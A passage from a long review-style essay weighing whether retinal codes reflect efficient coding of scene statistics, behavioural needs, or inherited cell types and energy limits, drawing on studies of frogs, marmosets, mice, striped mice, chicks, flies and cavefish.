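Barlow tested one behavioural prediction that he had made in advance. When the scene drifts sideways, a frog turns to follow it, but each eye triggers this turning for only one direction of drift. If the retina caused this selectivity, each eye's ganglion cells should respond only to that direction. Barlow (1969) recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* that the cells also responded to movement the frog would not have followed. A few seemed to prefer one direction, but usually not the predicted one. The result rules out a simple match between these cells and the turning behaviour, though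 the cells may help with other behaviours, such as catching flies.

### When a less variable feature is worth more

The two views can disagree about which features the eye should send to the brain. Suppose a scene has two independent features, with variances of 4 and 1, and the optic nerve has room for only one. The brain's best guess for the missing feature is that feature's average, which leaves a mean squared error equal to its variance. Sending the first feature leaves an error of 1 and sending the second leaves an error of 4, so a purely efficient code would carry the first.

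Now suppose that errors about the second feature are nine times as harmful to the animal, perhaps because that feature indicates prey. Weighting each variance by this harm gives 4 and 9. Sending the first feature now leaves a weighted error of 9, while sending the second leaves 4, so the better code sends the second. For a plant-eater beside the same pond, errors about the two features might be equally harmful, in which case it should send the first even though its input is identical.

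The statistics still matter. The second feature has a quarter of the first's variance, so it takes priority only if its errors are more than four times as harmful.

Behaviour should also affect the code most where capacity is scarce. If both features follow a bell-shaped distribution, each extra bit used for one can at best cut its squared error to a quarter. If errors in both features matter equally, the best way to divide 3 bits is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. If errors in the second matter nine times as much, the best split is about 1.2 and 1.8. Both animals now send both features, but with different precision.

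The frog does not quite fit this argument. Lettvin and colleagues report that it has about a million photoreceptors and half a million ganglion cells, a far milder reduction than in humans. If capacity is scarce in the frog, the shortage may be in the brain, because the optic tectum, where the nerve fibres end, has only about 250,000 cells.

Barlow argued in 1969 that the eye's signals should not depend on how harmful a mistake would be. His example was walking through a dark house towards a swing door. Whether to put out a hand depends on what he can see, how often the door is closed, and how bad it would be to walk into it. The eyes need only supply the probability of the input they received if the door were closed, and the probability of that same input if it were open. Later stages can then account for the harm, so the same signals can serve many decisions.

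This works if the retina sends everything those decisions might need. In the example with room for one feature, no later stage can recover the feature the retina discarded. Barlow's argument is therefore weaker when the optic nerve has less capacity.

### Redundant responses to natural gaze

The behavioural view would gain some support if retinas departed from efficient coding under natural conditions. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, looked for such departures in marmosets, a kind of small monkey. Earlier tests had mostly used still images or moving objects, but in natural conditions most of the change in a retina's input comes from eye and head movements.

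The recordings came from pieces of peripheral retina from three marmosets and covered 166 parasol and midget cells, including ON and OFF types of each. The stimuli were photographs whose motion followed recorded marmoset eye movements, with a new photograph every second.

Neighbouring OFF midget cells often fired at different moments, as efficient coding predicts, but neighbouring ON parasol cells fired together so often that their responses were almost as correlated as the light itself. At short distances, more than 20 percent of the information from a single parasol cell could be redundant, so two cells that carry 1 bit each might together carry less than 1.8 bits.

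The cause seems to be how parasol cells combine their inputs. Each cell adds up signals from many small subunits, which pass on excitation more readily than suppression, so light and dark patches inside the receptive field do not cancel. An edge or fine texture can therefore excite the cell even when the average brightness stays the same. When the gaze lands on a textured area, many parasol cells, both ON and OFF, fire together, and their surrounds do little to prevent it.

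The 20 percent figure does not by itself contradict efficient coding, since the ideal retina that Doi and colleagues calculated also kept some redundancy to protect against noise. The stronger evidence against efficient coding is that ON parasol cells, the most correlated type, also gave the most reliable responses. If the redundancy counteracted the cells' own noise, the least reliable cells should have been the most redundant. Karamanlis and colleagues do not rule out that parasol cells compensate for noise in midget cells, but they doubt it because the two groups feed different pathways and conduct signals at different speeds.

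The mouse results were similar. With gaze paths from freely moving mice, only one of four types of large ganglion cell removed most of the correlation, so the departure is not unique to marmosets. This only weakly supports the behavioural view, though, because mice and marmosets use their eyes differently and may have inherited the shared pattern.

### Stronger surrounds that barely whiten

*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) examined the surround. It used the responses of 172 cells from two marmoset retinas to a natural movie and to white noise, a flickering pattern with no correlations. For each cell, the researchers fitted one model to the movie responses and another to the noise responses, then compared the two receptive fields.

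Efficient coding predicts stronger surrounds for the movie, because only the movie has correlations to remove. It also predicts larger centres, because the movie's fine detail is weak compared with the noise. All four groups of cells had stronger surrounds during the movie, but only OFF midget cells had larger centres.

Although the surrounds changed in the predicted direction, they did little to whiten the movie. The researchers calculated how much each receptive field would flatten the movie's power spectrum, and in three of the four groups the effect was negligible. ON parasol cells flattened it by 3 percent with the receptive fields fitted to noise and by 10 percent with those fitted to the movie (the paper's discussion gives 5 and 13 percent). Artificial filters of the same size, designed to whiten the movie, flattened it by 88 percent.

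These results seem to conflict with those of Karamanlis and colleagues. The receptive fields of ON parasol cells whitened the movie most, yet these cells' responses were the most correlated. OFF midget cells had the least correlated responses, even though their receptive fields hardly whitened the movie. This is probably because the calculation covers only the linear part of each receptive field, while much of the correlation between parasol cells comes from the nonlinear part. The firing threshold or small eye movements could also whiten the signal, so the 2026 study does not rule out an efficient retina. The two studies also share several authors and a species, so they are not fully independent.

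Neither study tested what marmosets do with these signals. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that firing together helps to mark an important feature. A single cell may fire because of an edge or because the light changed, and a group of cells can distinguish the two. Karamanlis and colleagues also found that neighbouring cells sensitive to the direction of motion, a standard example of feature detectors, could be even more correlated than the stimulus. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but a failure of efficient coding is not in itself evidence for a behavioural explanation, because an inherited circuit that was never fully optimised could also produce redundant responses.

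### Evolving eyes for different tasks

Animal species with different tasks usually differ in habitat and ancestry too, which makes the effect of the task hard to isolate. Simulations can avoid this problem. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) describes a study in which simulated agents evolved their eyes, neural processing and behaviour together. The tasks were navigation, telling food from poison, and tracking, and different tasks led to different visual systems.

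That supports the claim that a task can shape an eye, though it cannot show that tasks shaped any particular animal's eye. It also doesn't fully separate behaviour from input statistics, because an agent that tracks a target moves differently from one that navigates, and so receives different images even in the same surroundings.

Other simulations suggest that input statistics can produce a useful ability without a specific demand for it. *Paleoinspired Vision* also cites work by Morgenstern and colleagues, who evolved networks on the statistics of natural light spectra. The networks developed colour constancy, which keeps an object's apparent colour stable when the lighting changes, although it was not a separate objective.

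### Can efficient coding include behaviour?

Supporters of efficient coding can reply that their theory has room for behaviour. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, writes theories of this kind in one general form. The best code is the set of cell properties θ that maximises the average of

U(θ) = U_obj(θ) − λC(θ).

U_obj measures how well the cell meets its objective, C is the energy or other resources it uses, and λ is the weight given to C. The average runs over the stimuli and responses that occur in the animal's life, including noise. In the two-feature example, U_obj is the negative of the weighted error, and pure efficiency is the special case where the two weights are equal.

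The objective in this formula can depend on behaviour. A frog that needs to know where the flies are still needs a certain number of bits to represent their locations, and an efficient code sends those bits using few resources. Młynarski concludes that feature detection and efficient coding are easy to reconcile.

A model he and a colleague published in 2021 shows how much the objective can matter. After a change in contrast, some ganglion cells become less sensitive and others more so, even when their input is identical. Simulated neurons reproduced both patterns when the objective for some was to encode each stimulus accurately and for others was to detect that the statistics had changed.

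Behaviour can also affect the code through the stimuli, since an animal's movements partly determine what reaches its eyes. In one simulation that Młynarski reviews, a system that viewed scenes in brief glimpses developed a region of sharp vision resembling a primate fovea, although its designers had not built one in.

Młynarski also weakens an argument that might favour the behavioural view, that a retina with dozens of cell types must have dozens of specialised jobs. When researchers optimised simulated populations of cells to encode natural videos, larger populations developed new cell types, even though every cell shared the same objective. The cells became different because duplicating their neighbours was wasteful.

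### Whether the broader theory is testable

The reply makes efficient coding more realistic but easier to fit to any result, because the harm from errors isn't fixed in advance. In the two-feature example, an observer can conclude that errors about the second feature do more than four times as much harm as errors about the first if the animal sends the second, and less than that if it sends the first. A neural network is easier to study in this respect, because researchers know the objective they chose for it.

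The version based on gaze is testable because researchers can measure eye movements separately from the neural code. Karamanlis and colleagues tested it with gaze recorded from each species, and the parasol cells still did not remove the correlations, contrary to the simplest prediction of efficient coding.

The weights on errors in each feature are harder to measure, but a theorist can estimate them in one habitat and keep them fixed in another. Suppose errors in the second feature are weighted nine times as heavily as errors in the first, and the second feature has a variance of 1. If the variance of the first feature doubles from 4 to 8, the best code should still send the second feature, because its weighted variance is 9. If the variance of the first rises to 10, the best code should switch to the first. An animal that switched too early, or never switched, would be evidence against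 that combination of objective and weights.

Młynarski calls for more rigorous tests of this sort, instead of loose comparisons between a model's features and a retina's. He also accepts that evolutionary pressures have shaped retinas in ways that the relatively simple objectives studied so far do not capture.

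## The view that ancestry and physical limits determine the code

On the third view, most of a species' retinal code was in place before the species reached its present habitat, and the habitat then adjusted it. Natural selection can only modify the cells an animal inherits, and it works within limits on energy, optic nerve size, image sharpness and the number of photons available.

Baden (2024), in *The vertebrate retina*, gives examples of animals that share a habitat and use their eyes in similar ways but have very different retinas, such as some birds and primates, or dolphins and fish. Dolphins lack cone types that many fish in the same water still have. If habitat determined most of the code, these retinas should be more alike.

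### Matching cell types across 17 species

The best evidence for an inherited code comes from gene expression. An animal's cells carry nearly the same genes, but each cell type uses a different set of them. Hahn and colleagues compared 17 species: 13 mammals, a chick, a lizard, a zebrafish and a lamprey. Within each species, they grouped cells with similar gene activity into clusters. Each cluster is probably one cell type or a few closely related ones.

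They then searched for orthotypes. An orthotype is a group of cell types in different species that match in gene expression and probably descend from one ancestral type. The calculation treated each class of cell, such as bipolar cells, separately:

1. Take at most 200 cells from each cluster, so that common types do not swamp rare ones.
2. Keep only the genes that have exactly one counterpart in every species compared (6,693 genes for the 13 mammals).
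3. Select the genes whose activity varies most from cell to cell, and use them to align the species with one another, which removes much of the overall difference between species.
4. Cluster the aligned cells from all the species together. Each new cluster is an orthotype.

Without the third step, bipolar cells grouped by species. The step also biases the method towards finding shared types, because it removes differences between species before the method looks for similarities. But the calculation used no information about which types should match, so types that researchers already knew to be related provide a fair check. Some ganglion cells, for example, contain their own light-sensitive protein, melanopsin, and help to set the body clock. The method grouped these cells into two orthotypes, which contained 35 clusters from 11 species. The melanopsin gene was active in 25 of those clusters.

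In mammals, 172 of 190 clusters of bipolar cells (91 percent) mapped mainly to one of 14 orthotypes. Among ganglion cells, 329 of 408 clusters (81 percent) mapped mainly to one of 21 orthotypes. Most of a mammal's ganglion cell types therefore have counterparts in other mammals, even though the sample included both hunters such as ferrets and grazers such as sheep.

### Why ganglion cells vary most

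The number of types varies more between species towards the output of the retina.

| Cell class | Types per species | Types per orthotype within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptors | 3–4 | 1 ± 0.05 |
| Horizontal cells | 1–2 | 1.1 ± 0.25 |
| Bipolar cells | 14 ± 2 | 1.13 ± 0.44 |
| Ganglion cells | 29 ± 10 | 1.62 ± 1.39 |

The standard deviation is about a third of the average for ganglion cells and a seventh for bipolar cells.

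Hahn and colleagues conclude that the outer retina uses a conserved set of parts, and that natural selection acts more strongly on the ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output. A likely reason is that all later signals depend on the photoreceptors, so changing them affects everything the eye sends to the brain, while a new type of ganglion cell can add one signal without changing the others.

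Their evidence for selection is stronger than their evidence that selection acts mainly on the retina's output. If gene activity changed only by random drift, the difference between two species should grow in proportion to their evolutionary distance. It grew much more slowly, as roughly the 0.23 to 0.35 power of that distance. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the distance multiplies the difference by only 1.23. Selection against harmful changes would slow divergence. But the pattern was similar in every class of cell, so it is not evidence that selection acts mainly on ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output.

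The claim about ganglion cells rests mainly on their more variable number of types, and weaker selection against change could produce that too. The count is also less certain for ganglion cells. Over a range of settings, the clustering produced 16 to 21 groups of bipolar cells but 26 to 46 groups of ganglion cells. (The published totals of 14 and 21 are lower, probably because Hahn and colleagues merged some similar groups.)

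### Midget cells and their mouse relatives

Midget cells give primates their sharp sight, and they had no known counterpart in other animals until Hahn and colleagues found one in the mouse's alpha cells. The match was unexpected because alpha cells are among the largest ganglion cells in the mouse retina, while midget cells are named for their small size. The counterparts make up about 2 percent of the mouse's ganglion cells, while midget cells make up more than 80 percent of ganglion cells in humans.

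Mice have four types of alpha cell: ON sustained, ON transient, OFF sustained and OFF transient. Sustained cells keep responding after the light changes, while transient cells respond briefly. The ON and OFF sustained types fell into the same orthotypes as the ON and OFF midget cells, and the ON and OFF transient types with the ON and OFF parasol cells.

Hahn and colleagues tested the match in three ways, first by checking properties that the calculation had not used. The paired types agreed in ON or OFF polarity, response timing, the retinal layer where they branch, and the bipolar cells that supply them.

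The second test looked for separate patterns of gene activity that distinguish mouse from primate, ON from OFF, and sustained from transient. Of 432 sets of four mouse cell types with suitable responses, the four alpha types fitted best.

In the third test, Hahn and colleagues treated the average gene activity of each of the four primate types as a corner of a shape, then looked for the four mouse types that formed the most similar shape. The alpha cells again ranked first among the 432 sets. When the search covered all 3,575,880 ways of assigning four of the mouse's 45 types to the corners, the alpha cells ranked second, behind a match the researchers considered biologically implausible.

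Recordings also provide some support. Karamanlis and colleagues tested these four alpha types in mice with natural video, and the sustained OFF type removed most of the correlation. Its counterpart in marmosets, the OFF midget cell, also had the least correlated responses.

Hahn and colleagues infer that the common ancestor of mammals already had cells of this kind, which became smaller and more numerous as primates evolved. They link this change to where the cells send their signals in the brain. Midget cells project almost entirely to the thalamus, which relays their signals to the visual cortex. In mice, the main target of ganglion cells is the superior colliculus, which largely serves reflexive movements, but alpha cells are two to four times as common among the cells that project to the thalamus as among ganglion cells overall.

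This is good evidence that primates inherited the cell type, but it also shows how much an inherited code can change, since the cell type's abundance differs about 40-fold between mice and humans. If a change that large counts as an adjustment, the claim that habitat "only adjusts" the code is very hard to disprove. The proportion may also vary within one eye. *Synchronization of visual perception within the human fovea* reports that midget cells make up about 90 percent of ganglion cells in the fovea and 40 to 45 percent in the periphery, although Hahn and colleagues describe their abundance in the two regions as similar.

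### Fewer matches in the chick

The bird and mammal lineages separated more than 300 million years ago, so birds allow a test over a longer span of evolution. Yamagata, Yan and Sanes (2021), in *A cell atlas of the chick retina based on single-cell transcriptomics*, examined about 40,000 cells from chick embryos and identified 136 mature cell types, including 41 types of ganglion cell. The total numbers of types were 129 in the mouse and 72 in the macaque.

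The major cell classes in the chick retina matched those of mice, macaques and humans, but the types within them matched less well. Yamagata and colleagues found relatives of the melanopsin-containing ganglion cells, but no close relatives of midget, parasol or alpha cells, or of the mouse's direction-selective cells.

Chicks are active by day and have rich colour vision, so in these respects their visual needs resemble a macaque's more than a mouse's do. Yet, as the ancestry view predicts, mice have counterparts of the macaque's main ganglion cell types and chicks apparently do not.

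However, some matches may be missing because of the method. Hahn and colleagues had only one bird, one reptile and one fish to compare with 13 mammals, and including them reduced the number of usable genes by 32 percent. Baden also cites gene-expression evidence of the two OFF alpha types in chickens and zebrafish. Even lampreys share many cell types with other vertebrates, although their ancestors separated over 500 million years ago. In *Molecular characterization of the sea lamprey retina illuminates the evolutionary origin of retinal cell types*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 74 cell types in the lamprey retina. Some of its ganglion cells do appear to be distinct.

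### Cell types that form without vision

A mouse's ganglion cells form before birth, but *Diversification of multipotential postmitotic mouse retinal ganglion cell precursors into discrete types* reports that image-forming vision begins about two weeks after birth, when the eyes open. The cells could still need visual input to finish developing.

In *Vision-Dependent and -Independent Molecular Maturation of Mouse Retinal Ganglion Cells*, Whitney, Butrus and colleagues (2023) tested this with mice raised in darkness, mice whose photoreceptors had degenerated, and mice without bipolar cells. Each group had all 45 types of ganglion cell. In these mice, 98.5 percent of the cells clearly belonged to a single type, but gene activity differed less between types than in normal mice.

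Some responses also develop without vision. *Identification of Retinal Ganglion Cells and Their Projections*, a study of cells that signal upward and downward motion, reports that one group of direction-selective cells had almost the same preferred direction in mice raised in darkness as in other mice. In *Direction-Selective Circuitry in Rat Retina*, Sun, Han and He (2011) used drugs to block several kinds of neural activity for more than two weeks from birth, and the direction-selective circuits still developed normally. Other properties depend more on experience. According to *Visual Deprivation Retards the Maturation of Dendritic Fields and Receptive Fields of Mouse Retinal Ganglion Cells*, visual experience affects how ganglion cells sort their branches into ON and OFF layers.

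So an individual mouse inherits much of its code, but this does not show why the species has that code. Natural selection could have fitted the retina to the scenes the mouse's ancestors saw, and each mouse would then inherit the fit. Natural selection corresponds to training in a neural network, so a mouse raised in darkness is more like a trained network that receives no further data than like an untrained one.

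### The cost of carrying information

Physical limits apply to animals of any ancestry. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) recorded from the same kind of photoreceptor in four fly species. They calculated how much information each cell carried and estimated how many molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel, it consumed.

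In bright light, the cells carried about 200 bits per second in one fruit fly species, 510 in another, 955 in a blowfly and 1,130 in a fleshfly. A roughly fivefold increase in information required about 25 times as much energy. A rough fit to the four species suggests that doubling a cell's maximum information rate multiplies its energy use by about 3.2. The blowfly's cell used about 7 billion ATP molecules per second, or about 7 million per bit.

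A photoreceptor in complete darkness still uses energy at about a fifth of its maximum rate, because it must stay ready to respond. Photoreceptors with higher maximum information rates also used more energy in the dark. Unused capacity therefore wastes energy, and natural selection should tend to remove it. In male blowflies, the photoreceptors that face forwards, towards approaching objects, have higher information rates than those that face sideways or backwards.

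In dim light, photon noise makes the extra capacity useless. A cell that averages 100 photons will typically receive about 10 more or fewer, which hides contrasts much smaller than 10 percent. With 10,000 photons, the variation is about 1 percent. When the cells received only 100 to 1,000 photons per second, all four species carried almost the same amount of information, although they differed fivefold in daylight.

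These limits affect how much information a cell can carry, but they don't determine which information it should carry. Efficient coding theory already includes them as noise and as penalties on resource use. They support the third explanation more directly when species inherit different limits and therefore need different codes for the same scene.

Ancestry and physical limits may explain why birds and mammals encode visual signals differently. Baden describes mammals as sending ON and OFF, fast and slow, and colour and brightness signals largely through separate fibres, which lets each fibre fire slowly and save energy. Most bird ganglion cells instead respond to both ON and OFF, with fast, spectrally simple information in the OFF response and slower, spectrally complex information in the ON response. This limits the number of fibres in the optic nerve but requires many more impulses. Baden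 suggests that birds may be able to sustain this higher firing because their neurons use less energy per impulse, though nobody has shown that this caused the difference.

### What blind cavefish save

The Mexican tetra has a sighted form that lives in rivers and an eyeless form that lives in caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated how much energy the sighted form uses for vision. They placed eyes and brains in artificial spinal fluid and measured how much oxygen the tissue used, according to Gizmodo.

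Vision accounted for 15 percent of resting metabolism in a fish weighing 1 gram and 5 percent in one weighing 8.5 grams. The share falls because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body. A young fish in a dark cave would therefore save substantial energy by not having eyes.

Researchers dispute whether this saving caused the loss. The saving would matter most if food were scarce, but *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few studies have directly examined whether food is limited in these caves, and that one experienced observer doubted it. Cave-dwelling electric fish are a possible counterexample. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that they have lost their eyes but still produce strong electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. Their eyes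 may instead have degenerated because harmful mutations no longer mattered.

Cavefish have other ways to save energy. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) found in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* that cavefish use 27 percent less energy than surface fish because their metabolism has no daily rhythm.

All three explanations predict that animals should lose their eyes in permanent darkness, where there is no visual input and no use for sight. The development of blind cavefish is better evidence for ancestry than their eye loss. According to BrainFacts' *How the Blind Cavefish Lost Its Sight* (2021), cavefish embryos still begin to form eyes, which start to break down by the fifth day.

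### Same cell type, different response

Two cells with matching gene expression can respond differently. Midget cells and their mouse counterparts share an orthotype, but the mouse cells have much larger receptive fields. Mice and rabbits both have starburst amacrine cells, which help ganglion cells detect the direction of motion. A rabbit's eye is larger, so the image of a moving object crosses its retina faster. Baden describes how the connections to the starburst cells differ between the two species, which tunes their circuits to different speeds. According to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2026), techniques that combine gene expression with a cell's shape, location and function should clarify how well gene-based types correspond to the older categories.

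Shared ancestry can also make two codes alike when their inputs differ. Mice and macaques could both have inherited sustained and transient cells from an early mammal, regardless of what either species sees today. Close relatives in different habitats start with nearly the same cells. For example, *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* reports that almost all the retinal cell clusters of the four-striped grass mouse match types in the laboratory mouse. An effect of habitat would therefore have to appear mainly in the proportions of those types or in how they respond.

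## Do different habitats produce different mixes of ganglion cells?

If closely related animals in different habitats differ in the proportions or responses of the cell types they share, ancestry cannot have fixed the whole code. The difference would most strongly support the idea that input statistics shape the code if researchers could have calculated its direction from those statistics beforehand.

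### A day-active mouse and a nocturnal one

*Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* (Allen et al., 2025) compares two members of the mouse family that are similar in size and diet. The laboratory mouse is nocturnal, like most of the family, while the four-striped mouse of sub-Saharan Africa is active by day.

The researchers recorded from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, in six striped mice and five laboratory mice. Each animal faced a screen that showed a two-second step of light, then a flicker that sped up from 1 to 8 cycles per second, then a flicker whose contrast rose from 3 to 97 percent. They found 611 light-responsive units (single neurons, as far as the electrodes could separate them) in striped mice and 422 in laboratory mice.

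Allen and colleagues pooled the units of both species and grouped them by the time course of their responses. Of the 15 clusters, 12 contained units from both species, and the average response within a shared cluster was much the same in both. But the proportions of units across the clusters differed greatly between the species. The three most common clusters in striped mice, all with brief ON-OFF responses, contained only 4 units from laboratory mice. The four most common clusters in laboratory mice, most with sustained ON responses, contained only 21 units from striped mice.

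| Measurement | Striped mouse (day) | Laboratory mouse (night) |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, as a share of photoreceptors | Over 65% | About 3% |
| Rod bipolar cells, as a share of bipolar cells | About 3.5% | About 43% |
| Most common response in the thalamus | ON-OFF | Sustained ON |
| Nonlinear units in the thalamus | At least 60% | About 25% |
| Median width of receptive field | 5.20° | 5.54° |
| Median response delay | 134 ms | 186 ms |
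| Finest grating that most units responded to | At least 1.2 cycles per degree | About 0.6 cycles per degree |

Striped mice can see gratings more than twice as fine as laboratory mice, yet their receptive fields are only 6 percent narrower. The nonlinear units probably account for much of the difference in acuity. At 1.2 cycles per degree, about six pairs of light and dark bars fit inside one receptive field. A nonlinear cell can still respond when the bars swap places because, as in the marmoset's parasol cells, the effects of light and dark patches do not cancel.

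To count nonlinear cells, Allen and colleagues swapped the light and dark bars of a grating and back again once per second. A linear cell responds once per cycle, while a nonlinear cell responds to both swaps, or twice per second. In both species, only the nonlinear cells responded to gratings finer than their receptive fields.

Some properties hardly differed between the two species. About 10 percent of units in each preferred a particular orientation, and sensitivity to motion direction had a similar distribution in both.

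### The same types in different proportions

Allen and colleagues compared gene expression in the two retinas to find the source of these differences. All 45 ganglion cell types in the laboratory mouse had a counterpart in the striped mouse. The eight most abundant ON types in the laboratory mouse were all scarcer in the striped mouse, while most OFF and ON-OFF types were more common.

The shift is already present in the bipolar cells, which send signals to the ganglion cells. Rod bipolar cells' share of the bipolar population is about 40 percentage points smaller in the striped mouse than in the laboratory mouse. ON bipolar cells fed by cones have about the same share in both species, so the share of OFF types must be larger in the striped mouse by nearly the same amount. Electrical recordings from the whole eye fit this pattern. The wave that OFF bipolar cells produce when a light goes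 out was at least as prominent as the ON wave in striped mice, whereas the ON wave dominated in laboratory mice.

Allen and colleagues conclude that evolution can change what a retina computes by adjusting the number of cells of each shared type, without adding new types. The evidence is good, but the gene-expression method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because it used classifiers trained on one species to label cells from the other, and such classifiers identify familiar types more readily than new ones. There are also small signs of new types. The striped mouse had 18 bipolar types and the laboratory mouse had 15, and three of the laboratory mouse's types each corresponded to two distinct types in the striped mouse.

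Some lineages lose cell types entirely. *Canonical PKCα-immunoreactive rod bipolar cells are present in nocturnal snakes* reports that day-active snakes lack the standard rod bipolar cell that nocturnal snakes have. In the striped mouse, this cell type became about 18 times less dense but did not disappear.

The result supports the ancestry view of which cell types a species has, but counts against its account of their proportions. Daylight alone doesn't determine the new mix. Primates are also active by day, but as Allen and colleagues note, they send the cortex a relatively unprocessed image through sustained, linear cells. Those cells are less common in the striped mouse than in its nocturnal relative. One possible reason is that a less processed image takes a larger brain to interpret, and primates have a greatly expanded visual cortex.

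### What one pair of species can show

A comparison of two species provides only one example of an evolutionary change of habit, however many neurons it includes. The striped mice and laboratory mice differ in daily rhythm, in the light they see by, and probably in their predators. The laboratory mice also came from an inbred strain, while the striped mice descended from wild animals about ten generations back. Any of these differences could have contributed to the difference in their retinas.

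The gene-expression atlas of the striped mouse came from two animals. Allen and colleagues did not record from its ganglion cells, so they labelled those cells ON or OFF based on the matching types in the laboratory mouse. The thalamic recordings independently support the labels, but the thalamus receives only part of the retina's output and can combine signals from different ganglion cells.

All the animals were under anaesthesia. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* found that ganglion cells in awake mice generally have a high baseline of activity, whereas many cells in isolated retinas are silent most of the time. Both species received the same anaesthetic, so the drug probably didn't create the difference between them, though it may have made it larger or smaller.

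The recordings also used light equivalent to a cloudy day, adjusted to each species' photoreceptors. This is a fair way to look for an inherited difference, because it stops the two retinas from adapting to different conditions. But it means the laboratory mouse's responses were measured in much brighter light than it normally uses.

Allen and colleagues show that the mix of cells changed along with the animal's way of life, but they did not measure the scenes the two species see or calculate what mix would suit those scenes. This is the most important gap for the explanation from input statistics, because it means the study does not show that anyone could have predicted the new mix.

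### Deriving two cell types from the statistics of movies

Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018), in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, did calculate a mix. They looked for the cells that would let a decoder reconstruct natural movies as accurately as possible for a given amount of firing. Their objective was

V − λ × (the sum of all cells' typical firing rates),

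where V is the share of the movie's variance that the decoder recovers, and λ sets the price of firing.

Their simplest example shows why more than one cell type can save energy. Two neighbouring photoreceptors have signals that each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If two identical cells each copy one photoreceptor, each has a typical rate of √1, so the total is 2. If instead one cell carries the sum of the two signals and the other carries the difference, each divided by √2, the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, and the typical rates add up to √1.8 + √0.2, or about 1.79. The decoder can recover the image equally well from either pair, but the specialised pair fires about 11 percent less.

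The energy saved by specialising depends on how energy use grows with firing rate. If it grew with the square of the rate, both pairs would use 2 units. Ocko and colleagues prove that specialising saves energy only when energy use grows more slowly than the square of the rate, and measurements suggest that it grows in direct proportion to the rate.

In natural movies, most of the power lies in coarse patterns that can change quickly and fine patterns that change slowly. A single cell type would need closely spaced cells to capture the fine patterns, and neighbouring cells would then all have to signal the same fast, coarse changes. In the best pair of types, one signals the coarse, fast patterns with a few large, fast, sensitive cells, like the primate's parasol cells, and the other signals the fine, slow patterns with many small, slow, less sensitive cells, like its midget cells.

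At the amount of firing that Ocko and colleagues examined most closely, using two cell types instead of one reduced the reconstruction error by 34 percent. A single type had to fire 50 percent more to match that accuracy.

Ocko and colleagues chose that amount of firing to make midget-like cells 93 percent of the total, as in part of the primate retina, so the model did not predict that figure. A better test is how the share changes across the retina, where the density of ganglion cells varies about a thousandfold. The model predicts a larger share of midget cells where ganglion cells are denser. After the researchers fitted one constant, the predicted curve closely matched estimates for the human retina.

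The curve suggests that input statistics alone don't determine the code, because the mix needed for the same movie statistics changes with cell density. Two species could therefore see identical scenes and still need different proportions of cell types because one has a larger eye or a thicker optic nerve. A comparison of habitats would have to correct for the total number of cells before attributing a difference in the mix to the scenes.

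Ocko and colleagues also simplified the movies, representing them by their power spectrum, with brightness distributed symmetrically around the average. When they trained a neural network to compress such movies using cells whose firing rates could not fall below zero, the midget-like and parasol-like cells each split into ON and OFF versions. They had set the ON and OFF populations to equal sizes because the input was symmetrical, so the model explains why both versions exist but not why one might outnumber the other.

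### Tests on human cells, and the other types

Soto and colleagues (2020) found that human midget and parasol cells cover adjacent ranges of detail and speed, and also compared ON cells with OFF cells. According to WashU Medicine's *Efficient information coding in the human retina*, they recorded from retinas recovered from eye surgery patients and used a flickering pattern to find which stimulus best activated each cell. Parasol cells had larger receptive fields, briefer responses and lower thresholds for firing than midget cells. Within both groups, ON cells had larger receptive fields and briefer responses than OFF cells, so the four kinds of cell responded to four ranges of size and speed with little overlap.

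When the researchers altered the cells' properties in a computer simulation, every change they tried made the signals less efficient, according to another account from WashU Medicine. This suggests that the human retina is at or near a local optimum, where small changes make it worse. A very different retina could still be better, and the result does not show that a human retina would be less efficient in another animal's habitat.

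Using a flickering pattern may also make the theory look better supported than it is. Karamanlis and colleagues found in marmosets that natural eye movements can produce correlated firing between different types of ganglion cell as well as within one type. Cells that divide up a flickering pattern neatly might therefore overlap more when an animal looks around.

Midget and parasol cells may also be unusually favourable cases. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) argues that removing redundancy requires only two ganglion cell types, one ON and one OFF, whereas mice have about 40. Ocko and colleagues raise the number to four, but they could not find a good match for their model in the mouse. The mouse's most numerous ganglion cell, W3, is a nonlinear detector that researchers think helps warn of predators overhead.

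*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Primates use midget and parasol cells for many tasks, and a code that serves many tasks resembles one that carries as much information as possible. A cell type that serves only two or three tasks should instead reflect what those tasks require. The paper also notes that most efficient coding models treat cells as nearly linear, and leaving out nonlinear responses can make different types look alike.

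If this view is right, scene statistics should best predict the mix of ganglion cells in animals whose cells have general uses. The striped mouse is a difficult case for the theory in this respect, because the units that became more common are mostly nonlinear.

### More dark than bright

*Retina is structured to process an excess of darkness in natural scenes* (Ratliff, Borghuis and colleagues, 2010) argues that OFF cells outnumber ON cells because natural scenes contain more dark contrast than bright.

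The excess comes from the uneven distribution of brightness. Suppose that nine out of ten points in a patch have a brightness of 9 and the tenth, perhaps a glint on a leaf, has a brightness of 19. The average is 10, so nine points are 10 percent darker than average and one is 90 percent brighter. If a retina has room for a limited number of cells, it makes sense to devote more of them to the contrasts that occur in more places.

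Ratliff and colleagues also built artificial images with the characteristics of natural ones and used them to test different ON and OFF mosaics, the grids that cells of each type form across the retina (Medical Xpress, 2010). In the best mosaics, OFF cells were smaller and more numerous than ON cells, as they are in the retina.

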